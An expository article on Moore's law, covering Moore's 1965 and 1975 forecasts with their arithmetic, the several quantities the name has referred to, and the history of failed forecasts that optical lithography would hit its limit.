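# Moore's law and the repeated forecasts of its end

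## What Moore's law says and what would count as its end

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a physical chemist who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and co-founded Intel in 1968, published the first version in 1965 as a ten-year forecast. The doubling continued for decades after that, though it slowed in 1975 and again around 2010. For most of that time, engineers and physicists, including Moore, kept forecasting that it would soon stop. Moore's law describes what an industry managed to manufacture and sell, and is not a law of physics. People have used the name for several different quantities, so whether it has ended depends on which one they mean.

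### Transistors, chips and nodes

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and computers use very large numbers of them to calculate and store data. In the early 1960s most circuits consisted of separate transistors, resistors, capacitors and diodes that workers wired together by hand on a board. An integrated circuit, or chip, has all these components and their wiring on one piece of silicon. According to *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), by the lithography specialist Chris Mack, Jean Hoerni invented the planar transistor, which lies flat in the silicon surface, at Fairchild in 1959. Robert Noyce, also at Fairchild, then showed that aluminium lines on top of an insulating layer could connect such transistors. Fairchild's first chip, announced in 1961, had four transistors.

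Manufacturers make many chips at once on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut it up. The share of chips that work is the yield. Manufacturers print the circuit pattern by lithography, projecting light onto the wafer through a mask. The smallest line or gap a process can print is its feature size. The narrowest feature on the first planar transistor was a metal line three thousandths of an inch wide (about 76 micrometres), according to Moore's *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995).

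A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. The industry named nodes after memory chips in the 1980s and after the length of the shrinking features from the early 1990s, but the names later stopped matching any dimension on the chip. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* gives the dimensions for the "5 nm" node as 48 nanometres from one transistor gate to the next and 36 nanometres from one metal line to the next. Because the name is not a measurement, reaching a "1 nm" node would not mean that chips must stop improving, even though one nanometre is scarcely the width of five silicon atoms.

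### The 1965 article

In 1965 integrated circuits cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and their main customers were NASA and the US military. The trade magazine *Electronics* asked Moore to forecast the next ten years of the components business. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that integration would become the cheap way to make electronics.

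Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled critics' objection that chips with several transistors would rarely work, because only 10 to 20 per cent of the transistors made at the time did. If each transistor works with probability 0.2 and failures are independent, a chip that needs eight working transistors will work with probability 0.2^8, or about one in 400,000. But failures are not independent, because a single defect on the wafer can ruin transistors that sit close together. In practice, Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum, a chip with eight transistors worked about as often as a single transistor did.

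Moore's curve of cost per component against components per chip is U-shaped. A piece of silicon and its package cost about the same however many components the silicon holds, so doubling the number of components in a simple circuit almost halves the cost of each one. But adding components also raises the chance that a defect spoils the chip, and past some point the spoiled chips cost more than the extra components save. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965.

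A toy calculation, simpler than anything in Moore's article, shows why the bottom of the U-shaped cost curve moves. Let a piece of silicon cost C, and let the yield of a chip with n components be e^(−n/m), where m is larger when defects are rarer. The cost per working component is then (C/n) · e^(n/m), which is lowest at n = m, at about 2.7 · C/m. If a cleaner process doubles m, the cheapest design per component has twice as many components at half the cost each, so the bottom of the curve moves right and down.

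For 1970 Moore expected a minimum at about 1,000 components per chip and a tenth of the 1965 cost per component. (Twenty times the components at a tenth of the cost makes a chip twice as expensive, so even the optimistic forecast did not have chips staying at the same cost.)

Moore made his forecast for 1975 by extending the line on a plot of only five real devices. All were from Fairchild, but he did not name them. David Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, worked out their likely identities from a sheet of Moore's notepaper that a colleague had kept for 50 years. The component counts, taken from EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*, are 1 for the 1959 device, 7 for 1962, 18 for 1963, 34 for 1964 and 58 for 1965. (EEJournal takes the 1959 device to be an older type of transistor, while Moore and Laws take it to be the planar transistor, but the count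 is 1 either way.) Going from 1 to 58 in six years takes 5.9 doublings, or about one a year. At one doubling a year, the count in 1975, sixteen years after 1959, would be 2^16, or 65,536, which matches the forecast of 65,000 components.

Five points from one company, the last of them a device still in the laboratory, are weak evidence for a thousandfold extrapolation. Moore himself said in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997) that he had no real feeling for how precise it was. A year before his 1965 article, he had heard Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predict 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer. Moore's team was struggling to make a handful, and he thought the number ridiculous, but the industry eventually reached it. Moore's own extrapolation was also accurate at first. The 1966 and 1967 chips on the same sheet of notepaper have about 125 and 264 components, close to the 128 and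 256 on his line. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because a colleague chose the chips to illustrate the trend for one of Moore's talks.

Moore also checked that 65,000 components would fit on a chip. With the tolerances already in use, a transistor needed a square two thousandths of an inch on a side. A square inch holds 250,000 such squares, so 65,000 components take up about a quarter of a square inch if the wiring runs in layers above them and wastes no space. Wafers were already an inch or more across. The forecast therefore depended on yields good enough to make a large chip worth selling, not on smaller transistors. Moore wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed" to achieve those yields.

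### Doubling times and growth rates

If a chip has N0 transistors at the start and the count doubles every T years, then after t years it has

N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/T)

and the growth per year is 2^(1/T) − 1.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Factor after 10 years | Factor after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 | 1.1 quadrillion |
| 18 months | 59% | 102 | 11 billion |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 | 33.6 million |
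| 26 months | 38% | 25 | 8.8 million |
| 3 years | 26% | 10 | 104,000 |

Doubling every two years for fifty years makes 25 doublings, which multiply the transistor count by about 33.6 million. Even a slowdown to three years per doubling would leave the count more than 300 times lower after the same fifty years.

Over decades, doubling every 18 months and doubling every two years give very different transistor counts, though people quote the two rates interchangeably. Tuomi (2002) tested them against Intel's processors in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. The first, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 in 2000 had 42 million. Doubling every 18 months from 1971 would have given about 1.5 billion, while doubling every two years would have given 52 million, close to the actual count.

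The 26-month row comes from Mollick (2006), who fitted a curve to 43 data points for DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Mollick found that transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months and gave the growth rate as 31 per cent a year. That is roughly the continuous rate (0.693 divided by 2.17 years gives 0.32). Compounded once a year, as in the table, the growth is 38 per cent.

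### One name, several quantities

Moore wrote that by 1995 the term "Moore's law" had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that forms a straight line on a logarithmic plot. People have used it for at least five different quantities.

Moore's original measure was the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. Components included resistors, which outnumbered transistors on many early chips. By 1975, when Moore lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, he was instead plotting the most complex chips on the market. He did not comment on the change, but Tuomi points it out. Later chips consist mostly of transistors, so people began counting only those. "Moore's law" without qualification now refers to the number of transistors per chip.

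Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area. The number of transistors on a chip equals density times area, so it can rise without any increase in density, as Moore's 1965 forecast allowed. Intel's 8080 processor of 1975 measured 20 square millimetres and Apple's M1 Max measures 425, by The Chip Letter's figures. With no change in density, that 21-fold increase in area would provide 4.4 doublings of the count, or almost nine years of Moore's law. Density can also rise without an increase in the count. Most chips in cars, appliances and toys never needed the largest possible number of transistors, and for those, Mack notes in IEEE Spectrum, manufacturers used finer features to make chips smaller and cheaper.

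Moore's law can also be judged by cost per transistor, which halves with each doubling of the count if a chip costs the same to make from one generation to the next. Mack estimates that in the decade before 2015 the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose about 10 per cent a year while the area per transistor shrank about 25 per cent. Since 1.10 × 0.75 is 0.825, a transistor still got 17 or 18 per cent cheaper each year, but a steep enough rise in processing costs would have stopped that decline while the count kept climbing. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* reports Google's claim that this happened. Over roughly those ten years Intel's top desktop chips went from a little over 2 billion transistors to about 25 billion. PC Gamer finds the claim hard to believe because the newer chip sells for less than the older one did, but retail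 prices are a poor guide to manufacturing cost, so the comparison does not refute it.

The best-known version, a doubling every 18 months, is about performance. Moore attributes it to Dave House, a colleague at Intel, who reasoned that if the transistor count doubles every two years and the transistors also get faster, computer performance should double sooner. "I never said 18 months," Moore told Scientific American. But Tuomi found that Intel's website credited Moore with an 18-month doubling of transistors in 2002. Performance can also rise with no change in the transistor count. Mollick's example is Intel's 486 processor, which ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989 and 41 million in a 1991 version with the same number of transistors.

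### What a forecast of the end has to specify

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, said that Moore's law was dead. The same month Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said it was "alive and well". The Chip Letter suggests that loose definitions may explain the disagreement, and both statements could be true if they referred to different quantities among the five. A forecast of the end can be scored only if it includes a quantity, a date and a reason.

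Defining the quantity also requires saying which chips count and when a chip counts as having arrived. Tuomi shows that the 16-kilobit DRAM belongs in 1976 if the criterion is availability and in about 1983 if it is peak shipments. At a two-year doubling time, the number of components grows by a factor of 11 over those seven years. The same problem affects Moore's forecast of 65,000 components for 1975. The chip that came nearest was an Intel memory device with some 32,000 components, about half the forecast. Mack considers the forecast very nearly right, and as an estimate of the growth rate it was, since the number doubled nine times in ten years instead of ten. Tuomi considers it wrong because Moore had forecast the number of components on the cheapest design, and Intel soon withdrew this chip, which was probably never the cheapest per component. Intel's best-known processor of that period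 had 4,500 transistors.

A forecaster also has to say how much slowing amounts to an end. The transistor count on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33, then every 54 during the Pentium years. By 1997 the Pentium II had only about 40 per cent of the transistors that a two-year doubling from 1971 would give. Anyone who declared the end then would have looked wrong three years later, when the Pentium 4 was back at 80 per cent, largely because Intel had moved memory onto the processor chip. Tuomi concludes from this irregularity that Moore's law was never valid. That seems too strong for a trend that came within a fifth of the predicted number after 29 years, but the irregularity is a good reason not to read much into any five-year stretch.

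The date has to be fixed. Intel's Mark Bohr joked that the end of Moore's law is "always 10 years away", and nobody can score a forecast that moves along with the calendar. Dates that come from physical limits also carry a large margin of error. Suppose someone correctly sees that a limit exists but puts the maximum count ten times too low. Ten is 3.3 doublings, so the forecast end comes 6.6 years too early. If the mistake is a factor of ten in the smallest possible feature size, the density is off by a factor of a hundred and the date by 13 years. (Tuomi writes that such errors shift the date by a few months at most, which is far too little.)

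A forecaster's reason matters because manufacturers may find a way around an obstacle the forecaster correctly identified, or the forecaster may get the date right by luck. In an interview with Engineer Live (2005), Moore gave the industry 10 to 20 years before feature sizes reached a fundamental limit, the size of atoms. He set no limit on the transistor count, and said progress would continue even after that point because engineers would still have an enormous number of transistors to design with.

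Mack's forecast in a 2015 IEEE Spectrum article has all the parts. Chipmakers were printing their finest features in two passes, and considering three or four, because a new kind of lithography was more than a decade late. Mack suggested that 2015 might therefore be the year the cost of a transistor stopped falling and began to rise.

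## 1975: Moore's forecast of a slower rate

Ten years after his first article, Moore forecast that the number of components on the most complex chips, which had been doubling every year, would double every two years from about 1980. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the past growth into three causes and asked how much longer each could continue. He forecast a slower rate because he concluded that one cause had almost run out. He still expected chips to improve, and he had no physical limit in mind. The new rate turned out about right, but the change came at once instead of five years later.

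### Where the growth had come from

Moore compared the first planar transistor, from 1959, with the most complex chip of 1975, a 16,384-bit memory. At one doubling a year, the number of components would have grown about 65,000-fold. Chip area had grown only about 20-fold, so most of the increase had to come from higher density.

Finer lines accounted for part of the increase in density. Lines were about 25 micrometres wide in the integrated circuits of 1961 and 5 micrometres wide in the 1975 memory. A component's area falls with the square of its dimensions, so lines five times finer allow 25 times as many components in the same space. Moore averaged the widths of the lines and the gaps between them, because the gaps matter as much as the lines. He left out the 1959 transistor, whose dimensions were deliberately cautious, and fitted a straight line to the other points on a logarithmic scale.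 Over the full sixteen years, this trend gives a 32-fold gain in density.

Larger chips and finer lines explain a factor of 20 × 32, or 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less space. Wiring and the barriers that isolate components from each other took up much of the surface of early chips. Engineers found more compact barriers and designed components closer to the smallest size the process allowed. In his 1995 review, Moore also credited the move to MOS circuits. MOS transistors, in which a thin insulating layer separates the gate electrode from the current it switches, pack more tightly than the older bipolar type.

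Because the three factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is in doublings:

| Cause | Factor, 1959 to 1975 | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| Cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 | 42% |
| All three | about 65,000 | 16 | 100% |

### How long each cause could last

Chip area could grow only as fast as manufacturers reduced defects. Moore did not consider the defects fundamental and expected manufacturers to keep removing them as long as doing so was profitable. His trend line implied a chip 0.3 inches on a side by 1980, which was small compared with the 3-inch wafers already in wide use.

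Lines could also still be made finer. Laboratories had made single devices smaller than a micrometre, and Moore expected no basic problem until lines and gaps averaged a micrometre or less. Going from 5 micrometres to 1 would raise density 25-fold, which would take about fifteen more years at the pace since 1959.

Cleverness, by contrast, had a limit, because designers can only remove wasted space until none is left. The 1975 memory was a charge-coupled device, or CCD, which stores each bit as a packet of electric charge under a row of electrodes. Changing the voltages on the electrodes passes the packets along the row to an output at its end. Components inside the row need no contacts of their own, so the electrodes can sit as close together as the process allows. Moore doubted that better packing could add even a factor of four to this design, and he took four, or two doublings, as the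 limit for cleverness as a whole. Cleverness had contributed almost seven doublings in the previous sixteen years.

Moore's argument was about components per unit of area, but memory customers pay for bits. *Device Design for CCD Digital Memory*, a 1976 paper by Amelio of Fairchild's research laboratory, described ways to store more bits with the same number of electrodes. The usual designs needed at least two electrodes per bit, but a more elaborate sequence of voltages could store, for example, five bits under six electrodes. Amelio also mentioned storing four levels of charge instead of two, which would put two bits in each packet, though nobody had yet designed such a chip. Clever design could therefore still lower the cost of a bit somewhat, even if Moore was right that it could add little to the component count.

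### From shares to a doubling time

Without cleverness, the component count would grow only as fast as larger chips and finer lines allowed. Moore counted two components per bit, so the 1975 memory had about 32,000, and the actual increase since 1959 was 15 doublings rather than 16. If larger chips and finer lines accounted for half of those, they had produced 7.5 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 2.1 years, which Moore rounded to two.

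Moore had rounded the share of growth due to larger chips and finer features to one half. On rereading his plot in 1995, he put it at "more like 60 percent" and explained that he had not thought the data good enough to insist on the difference. Sixty per cent of 15 doublings is 9, or one every 1.8 years. The factors in the 1975 paper support the higher share, since they multiply to 640, or 9.3 doublings, which is 58 per cent of 16 doublings or 62 per cent of 15.

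In his 2006 history of the law, Mollick reports that Moore attributed a little over two thirds of the increase to larger chips and finer features. Two thirds would be 10 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.6 years. Neither of Moore's papers gives that share, and it does not follow from his numbers.

These small differences add up over twenty years. The last chip on Moore's 1995 chart is the 64-megabit DRAM, which he expected that year or the next. It uses one transistor per bit, or about 67 million in total. Each projection in the table starts from the 32,768 components of 1975.

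| Projection | Doubling time | Count in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's forecast, with the change in 1980 | 1 year, then 2 years | 190 million |
| Two-year doubling from 1975 | 2 years | 34 million |
| Half of the past growth, from 1975 | 2.1 years | 22 million |
| 60% of the past growth, from 1975 | 1.8 years | 80 million |
| Two thirds of the past growth, from 1975 | 1.6 years | 190 million |
| 64-megabit DRAM | 1.8 years | 67 million |

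Moore's published forecast was almost three times too high by 1995. The 60 per cent line, which he could have drawn from the same data, was within about 20 per cent of the actual figure. Moore wrote that if he had believed his data and drawn that line, he would have had "much more reason to be proud" of his predictions.

The match is a little less exact than it looks in the table. The 1975 figure includes two components per bit, while the 1995 chart includes only transistors. Each DRAM cell also has a capacitor, and counting it would double the 1995 figure and shorten the doubling time to 1.7 years. That is still much closer to 60 per cent than to half.

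### Why the change came early

By Moore's reasoning, the rate should have fallen as soon as cleverness ran out, which he put at about 1975. "My data said it ought to change right then," Moore recalled in a 2003 talk. He forecast a later change because he had seen two charge-coupled memories in Intel's laboratory: a 64-kilobit one, with more than 128,000 components, that was almost ready to announce, and a 256-kilobit one still in development. At the old rate of annual doubling, chips of those sizes were due in 1977 and 1979, so these products would have kept that rate going until nearly 1980.

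Other insiders expected the same. Amelio predicted that by 1980 manufacturers would ship more bits of charge-coupled memory a year than of any other semiconductor memory, at about a quarter of the price per bit of ordinary MOS memory. The price mattered because charge-coupled memory was slow. Data came out in sequence, and an average request on the planned 64-kilobit chip would take up to half a millisecond. Amelio estimated that charge-coupled memory had to be two to four times cheaper than random-access memory to be viable.

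He had also planned for stray current, which slowly adds charge to a stored packet, so designers filled each packet to only about three quarters of its capacity. But the packets were so small that a sudden burst of charge could swamp them. Amelio wanted a circuit that could detect 50 femtocoulombs, or about 300,000 electrons.

Such bursts turned out to come from the chips' own packages. According to *Timothy C. May*, a biography on the engineering history website ETHW, May, a physicist at Intel, discovered in February 1977 that traces of radioactive elements in the packaging caused random single-bit errors. The elements gave off alpha particles, which free electrons as they pass through silicon. The errors were hard to track down because they left no lasting damage and did not repeat.

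DRAM had the same problem, but charge-coupled memories were especially sensitive, and a single particle could wipe out several bits. Intel used its charge-coupled chips to study the errors and test remedies. Moore wrote in 2006 that Intel introduced no more charge-coupled memories after its first. The Computer History Museum's *1977* lists charge-coupled memory among technologies that many vendors announced with great fanfare but that failed in the market. Charge-coupled devices came to be used in cameras, where sensitivity to radiation is an advantage.

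Without the 64- and 256-kilobit chips to keep the industry on the old curve, the component count grew more slowly from 1975 onwards. Mollick suggests that the law seemed accurate partly because Moore had inside knowledge of products a year or two before their release. In 1975 that knowledge made his forecast worse. "I knew too much," Moore wrote. He had good grounds for expecting the new memories, and no one could have allowed for an effect that May discovered two years later. Still, his forecast of a delay relied on the success of one product line, whereas he had sixteen years of data to support the slower rate.

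### Mollick's case that there were several laws

Moore changed the doubling time in 1975, but people continued to speak of one law. Mollick argues that Moore's law is a series of laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. In his view, it seems accurate because each version was introduced in time to fit new conditions, and later readers took them all for one. The 1965 version concerned the cheapest way to build a circuit, when chips still competed with separate components. The 1975 version concerned technical causes, and by the early 1980s people understood the law as a rule about DRAM.

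Part of Mollick's evidence is a gap in the 1975 chart, which has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore said in 1979 that it was difficult to find products from those years that came close to the possible limit. Mollick infers that the chips Moore left out would have fallen below the line and made the chart look much less regular. But Mollick could not find their transistor counts, and the two chips from 1966 and 1967 on Moore's notepaper lie almost exactly on the line. The gap also does not change the average growth from 1959 to 1975, which depends on the first and last chips. Mollick's evidence does show that Moore was plotting the most that manufacturers could achieve, which in some years was well above what they sold.

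That qualification soon disappeared. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, published articles in *Science* and *Scientific American* that reused Moore's charts without adding any newer chips. Moore's label had included the words "complex integrated circuits", but Noyce used only "circuit complexity", as if the line described chips in general. Mollick credits Noyce with the first use of the phrase "Moore's law" in a general publication. An industry analyst wrote in 1981 that others had widely copied the charts. Mollick admits that this evidence for Noyce's influence is circumstantial, but it plausibly explains how a line through selected chips became a general law.

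The switch to DRAM made the trend easier to see. A DRAM repeats one small cell many times, so it is easy to design, and manufacturers could use their newest processes on it. It was usually the densest chip on the market. Processors need many specialised parts and fell below the curve, so they disappeared from the charts for a while. They later returned with their own measures, such as speed.

Mollick also argues that people settled the law's rate only after the fact. Moore had written that the new slope "might approximate" a doubling every two years, which was loose enough to fit a range of outcomes, including the 26-month doubling time in Mollick's DRAM fit. Mollick's curve explains 76 per cent of the variation across five generations of chips. His objection is fair about the exact number. But the fit is to transistor density and leaves out the growth in chip area, so it cannot show that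 the number of transistors per chip doubled every 26 months.

Mollick's fit also casts doubt on Moore's claim that cleverness stopped mattering once charge-coupled memories failed, and that later gains in DRAM came only from finer lines and larger chips. Moore said in 2003 that the industry had for many years halved its line widths about every six years, which doubles density every three. At that rate density doubles 5.3 times in sixteen years, compared with 7.4 times if it doubles every 26 months. Finer lines do not explain the difference, a factor of about four, and neither do larger chips, since density does not depend on area. Designers must have found other ways to pack DRAM cells more tightly. They had more room to do so than with charge-coupled memory cells, which Amelio estimated could be about half the size. The data are so scattered that the factor of four is only approximate, but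 it suggests that Moore's forecast came out well partly because two errors offset each other. Cleverness kept contributing for somewhat longer than he expected, and chip area, as he noted in 1995, grew slightly more slowly.

### Line widths on one curve for 35 years

Mollick's argument succeeds against the use of "Moore's law" as a name for one unchanging rule. It is weaker against the 1975 forecast, because Moore published the lower rate before the slowdown was visible and gave a reason for it. It also does not explain why finer lines kept to their old trend. In 1995 Moore found that the density gain from finer lines had followed the curve of its first fifteen years almost exactly for 35 years in all, through a several-thousandfold increase. He measured it the same way throughout, from the average of line width and spacing, so a change of definition cannot explain the result.

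A self-fulfilling prophecy cannot explain the whole trend either. According to Moore's 2006 account, the industry did not explicitly analyse its pace at first, and only later recognised the pattern and deliberately tried to continue it. From then on the trend was partly a target, so its later years are weaker evidence of what would have happened without one.

Finer lines alone would have doubled the number of components only about every three years. The faster rates of Moore's law also required larger chips and better packing, and growth slowed when one of these contributed less. These changes in rate explain why Mollick could find several laws in the same decades in which Moore found one steady curve.

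Steady growth in the past did not guarantee that a trend would last. In the 1975 paper Moore also remarked that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and would continue to grow. A colleague at Intel later worked out that this trend implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. The large wafers that Moore admired in 2006 measured 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches.

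## Forecasts that optical lithography would reach its limit

Finer lines were the steadiest contributor to Moore's law, and manufacturers produced them by optical lithography, which prints circuits with visible or ultraviolet light. People in the industry kept expecting this method to fail. *The Development of Device Lithography* (Herriott, 1983) reported that engineers had assumed since the early 1970s that optical machines were at their limit and would be replaced within a few years. Manufacturers printed their leading chips with these machines until 2018, and they still use them for many layers. The forecasters' calculations were often about right for the machines of the day.

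### How light prints a pattern

A manufacturer coats the wafer with resist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. Light passes through the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the circuit, and a lens projects the image onto the resist. A developer solution washes away the exposed resist. The remaining resist protects the material under it while the manufacturer etches the uncovered areas. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) reports that a chip could need as many as twenty such rounds in the early 1990s. Each layer has to line up with the ones below it.

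The lens limits how fine the pattern can be, because light spreads out when it passes through small openings. For a pattern of parallel lines that repeats after a distance p on the wafer, some of the light of wavelength λ goes straight on, and some goes off in side beams at an angle whose sine is λ/p. Finer lines therefore send the side beams further out. The lens has to collect and combine at least two beams to form stripes, because a single beam produces only even brightness. If the lens is too narrow, it misses the side beams and the lines disappear from the image.

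The general formula is

smallest half-pitch = k1 · λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance between the centers of neighboring lines, which equals the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. NA is the numerical aperture, n · sin θ, where n is the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer (1 for air) and θ is half the angle of the cone of light that converges on a point of the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the resist, the mask, the direction of the light and how well the manufacturer controls the process.

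If the light hits the mask head-on, the lens must accept a side beam at an angle whose sine is λ/p. The smallest p is then λ/NA, and k1 is 0.5. If the light comes in at a slant, the straight beam can enter at one edge of the lens and a side beam at the opposite edge. The two beams can then be twice as far apart, which lowers k1 to 0.25, the minimum for a single exposure of regular lines.

A second formula gives the depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp:

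depth of focus = k2 · λ / NA²

Halving the wavelength halves both the line width and the depth of focus. Doubling the aperture also halves the line width, but it cuts the depth of focus to a quarter.

### From contact printing to steppers

The first chipmakers used a vacuum to press the mask against the resist and shone light through it, with no lens between the mask and the wafer. Particles of the mask's coating stuck to the resist, contaminating that wafer and leaving a hole in the mask that spoiled later ones. Herriott reports that, for critical layers, manufacturers sometimes threw a mask away after ten wafers.

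Leaving a gap of about 10 micrometres between mask and wafer prevented the damage, but the light spread out in the gap and blurred the pattern by roughly the square root of wavelength times gap, or 2 micrometres for violet light of 400 nm. Projection through a lens avoided both problems, but the best conventional lenses could resolve only about 100 million spots, enough for a square centimetre of one-micrometre features but far too few for a whole wafer.

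In 1973 the equipment maker Perkin-Elmer got around this with the Micralign, which used curved mirrors instead of a lens. The mirrors formed a sharp image only in a narrow ring, so the machine moved the mask and wafer together past an arc of the ring until it had exposed the whole wafer. Later versions printed 2-micrometre features across a 4-inch wafer, or 2.5 billion spots. Scanners of this type dominated the market four years after their launch, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*. They also helped Moore's law by reducing defects, which made larger chips possible. Moore credited much of that reduction to the move from contact printing to projection.

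The stepper, which came into use at the end of the 1970s, exposes about a square centimetre of the wafer, moves the wafer along and exposes the next. Its lens covers a small area, so it can have a larger aperture. The pattern on the mask was ten times larger than on the wafer, later four or five times, so errors in the mask shrank along with the pattern. But a speck of dirt on the mask could ruin every chip on the wafer, and a stepper handled 30 to 40 wafers an hour when a new scanner handled 100. Herriott, who worked for Perkin-Elmer, thought that scanners had a clear advantage in capacity per dollar. Manufacturers still switched to steppers for their finest layers, and by the late 1990s they were buying machines that combined the two methods, scanning the mask across one small field before stepping to the next.

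### The limit of about one micron

Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the lithography equipment business and reconstructed the calculation behind the forecasts of the late 1970s. Machines then used light of 436 nm from a mercury lamp. With an aperture of 0.167 and a k1 of 1, the formula gives a smallest feature of 2.6 micrometres. Experts doubted that wavelengths below about 240 nm would be usable, which put the limit for optical lithography in general at 240/0.167 nm, or 1.44 micrometres. (Henderson calls the 240 nm light the "i-line", but the i-line of a mercury lamp is at 365 nm.)

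If line widths halved every six years from the 5 micrometres of 1975, they would reach 1.44 micrometres in about 1986. That date fits the common expectation at the time that optical printing would stop being useful by the mid-1980s.

The figure of 0.167 for the aperture came partly from the depth of focus. Wafers were not flat, so manufacturers wanted the image to stay sharp over a depth of at least three times the width of the smallest feature. Dividing the depth of focus by that width gives (k2/k1)/NA. With a k2 of 0.5 and a k1 of 1, the ratio is 0.5/NA, whatever the wavelength, so a ratio of at least three requires an aperture of 0.167 or less. By this reasoning, a larger aperture would not help, because the finer lines it could print would not stay in focus across the wafer.

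The experts had two more reasons to regard 0.167 as the limit. The mirrors in scanners were hard to build with a larger aperture, and glass lenses seemed to have little left to improve. All three reasons stopped holding within about a decade. Steppers used glass lenses instead of mirrors, and the Japanese optics companies Nikon and Canon, which entered the business in the early 1980s, found ways to make these lenses much larger. Manufacturers learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the feature size, which allows an aperture of 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control also lowered k1 to 0.8 in production. With light of 365 nm, these values give a feature size of 0.58 micrometres, and by 1993 chips with half-micrometre features were in full production.

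The forecast was only a little pessimistic about the scanner. Herriott gives 1.25 micrometres in visible light for Perkin-Elmer's newest model, and somewhat less than a micrometre in ultraviolet. But the forecast was badly wrong about optical lithography as a whole, because the experts mistook the properties of one kind of machine for properties of light.

The better-known version of the forecast put the limit at one micron (micrometre). *The Future of Manufacturing with Optical Microlithography*, published in Optics & Photonics News in 1990, attributes it to supporters of rival techniques and to others who underestimated the toolmakers. The supporters of rival techniques had an interest in a low limit. But Moore said in 1995 that "some of us" had believed the forecast too, and he ran a company that bought lithography machines and had good reason to hope they would keep improving.

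Herriott reports that the main difficulties in practice were at first aligning one layer with the next and keeping line widths uniform, rather than resolution. A shorter wavelength does not in itself help with either.

### X-rays and electron beams

The wavelength of light appeared to be the obstacle, so before 1970 companies began investing in electron beams and X-rays, which have much shorter wavelengths. By Henderson's account, IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

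Electron beams had by far the best resolution. In 2005, Fabian Pease recalled that researchers had used them to draw lines under 100 nm wide in 1960 and a 10 nm feature three years later. But a beam has to draw the pattern spot by spot. A 5-inch wafer contains about 200 billion quarter-micrometre squares. At 500 million squares a second, the fastest rate Herriott gives, one layer takes almost seven minutes, and halving the width of the squares quadruples the time. A stronger beam would be faster, but its electrons interfere with each other. Light exposes the whole field at once, however much detail it contains. Electron beams therefore found their lasting use in making masks, because a mask is drawn once and then used to expose many wafers.

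X-rays can expose a large area at once, but no lens could focus them, so X-ray lithography went back to casting a shadow through a mask held just above the wafer. The mask was a membrane a few micrometres thick, with a pattern about a micrometre thick in gold or another metal, and it tended to distort during and after manufacture. It had to be the same size as the finished pattern, so its distortions were printed at full size, whereas a stepper shrank its mask's errors four to ten times. Making X-rays bright enough was also expensive. By the 1980s the plan was to use synchrotrons, ring-shaped particle accelerators that emit intense X-rays, according to siliconindia's *The triumph of modern lithography*.

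Even the advantage of X-rays in resolution was smaller than the wavelengths suggest. By the same rule of thumb as for light, 1 nm X-rays blur by about 0.22 micrometres when they cross a gap of 50 micrometres, the largest Herriott mentions. To print features of 0.1 micrometres, the manufacturer would have to hold the fragile membrane within about 10 micrometres of the wafer without touching it.

Optical machines meanwhile kept improving. The first X-ray machines were designed for features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, which would have been small enough if optical lithography had reached its limit when forecast. By 1994, Henderson writes, an X-ray machine had to achieve about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. Physics Today's *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X‐Ray Lithography* (1991) still predicted that optics would last only through the 64-megabit memory chip and that the 256-megabit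 chip would "probably require" soft (long-wavelength) X-rays. Manufacturers made the 256-megabit chip with ultraviolet light. Pease concluded that a new technique must be ten times better than an established one to displace it. Ten is a rough figure, but electron beams show that even much finer resolution does not make up for low speed.

Henderson points out that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, the forecast would have looked like a correct deduction from physics. Historians could have written that optical lithography ran out of wavelengths, and nobody would have learned how much larger the lenses could become. Such a forecast can also help make itself true by directing money away from the old technique, though in this case optical toolmakers kept investing. In the same paper, Henderson reports that the industry's experts now expected optical lithography to reach its limit at about 0.2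 micrometres and to no longer be used for the most advanced work within three or four years.

### Moore's doubt and the 0.1-micron forecast

In 1995, Moore suggested a similar limit. He doubted that manufacturers would be comfortable using conventional optics at 0.18 micrometres, and he saw no way to use them for smaller features. He acknowledged that people had said the same about one micrometre, but he thought the materials now posed a more fundamental problem, because features below 0.2 micrometres would need light that almost all materials absorb.

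Four years later, manufacturers were printing 180 nm features in production with 248 nm light, according to *Optical lithography to 2000 and beyond* (Burggraaf, 1999). One of the machines had a numerical aperture of 0.63, so k1 must have been about 0.46. With the k1 of 0.8 that was normal a few years earlier, the same machine could not have printed features smaller than 315 nm.

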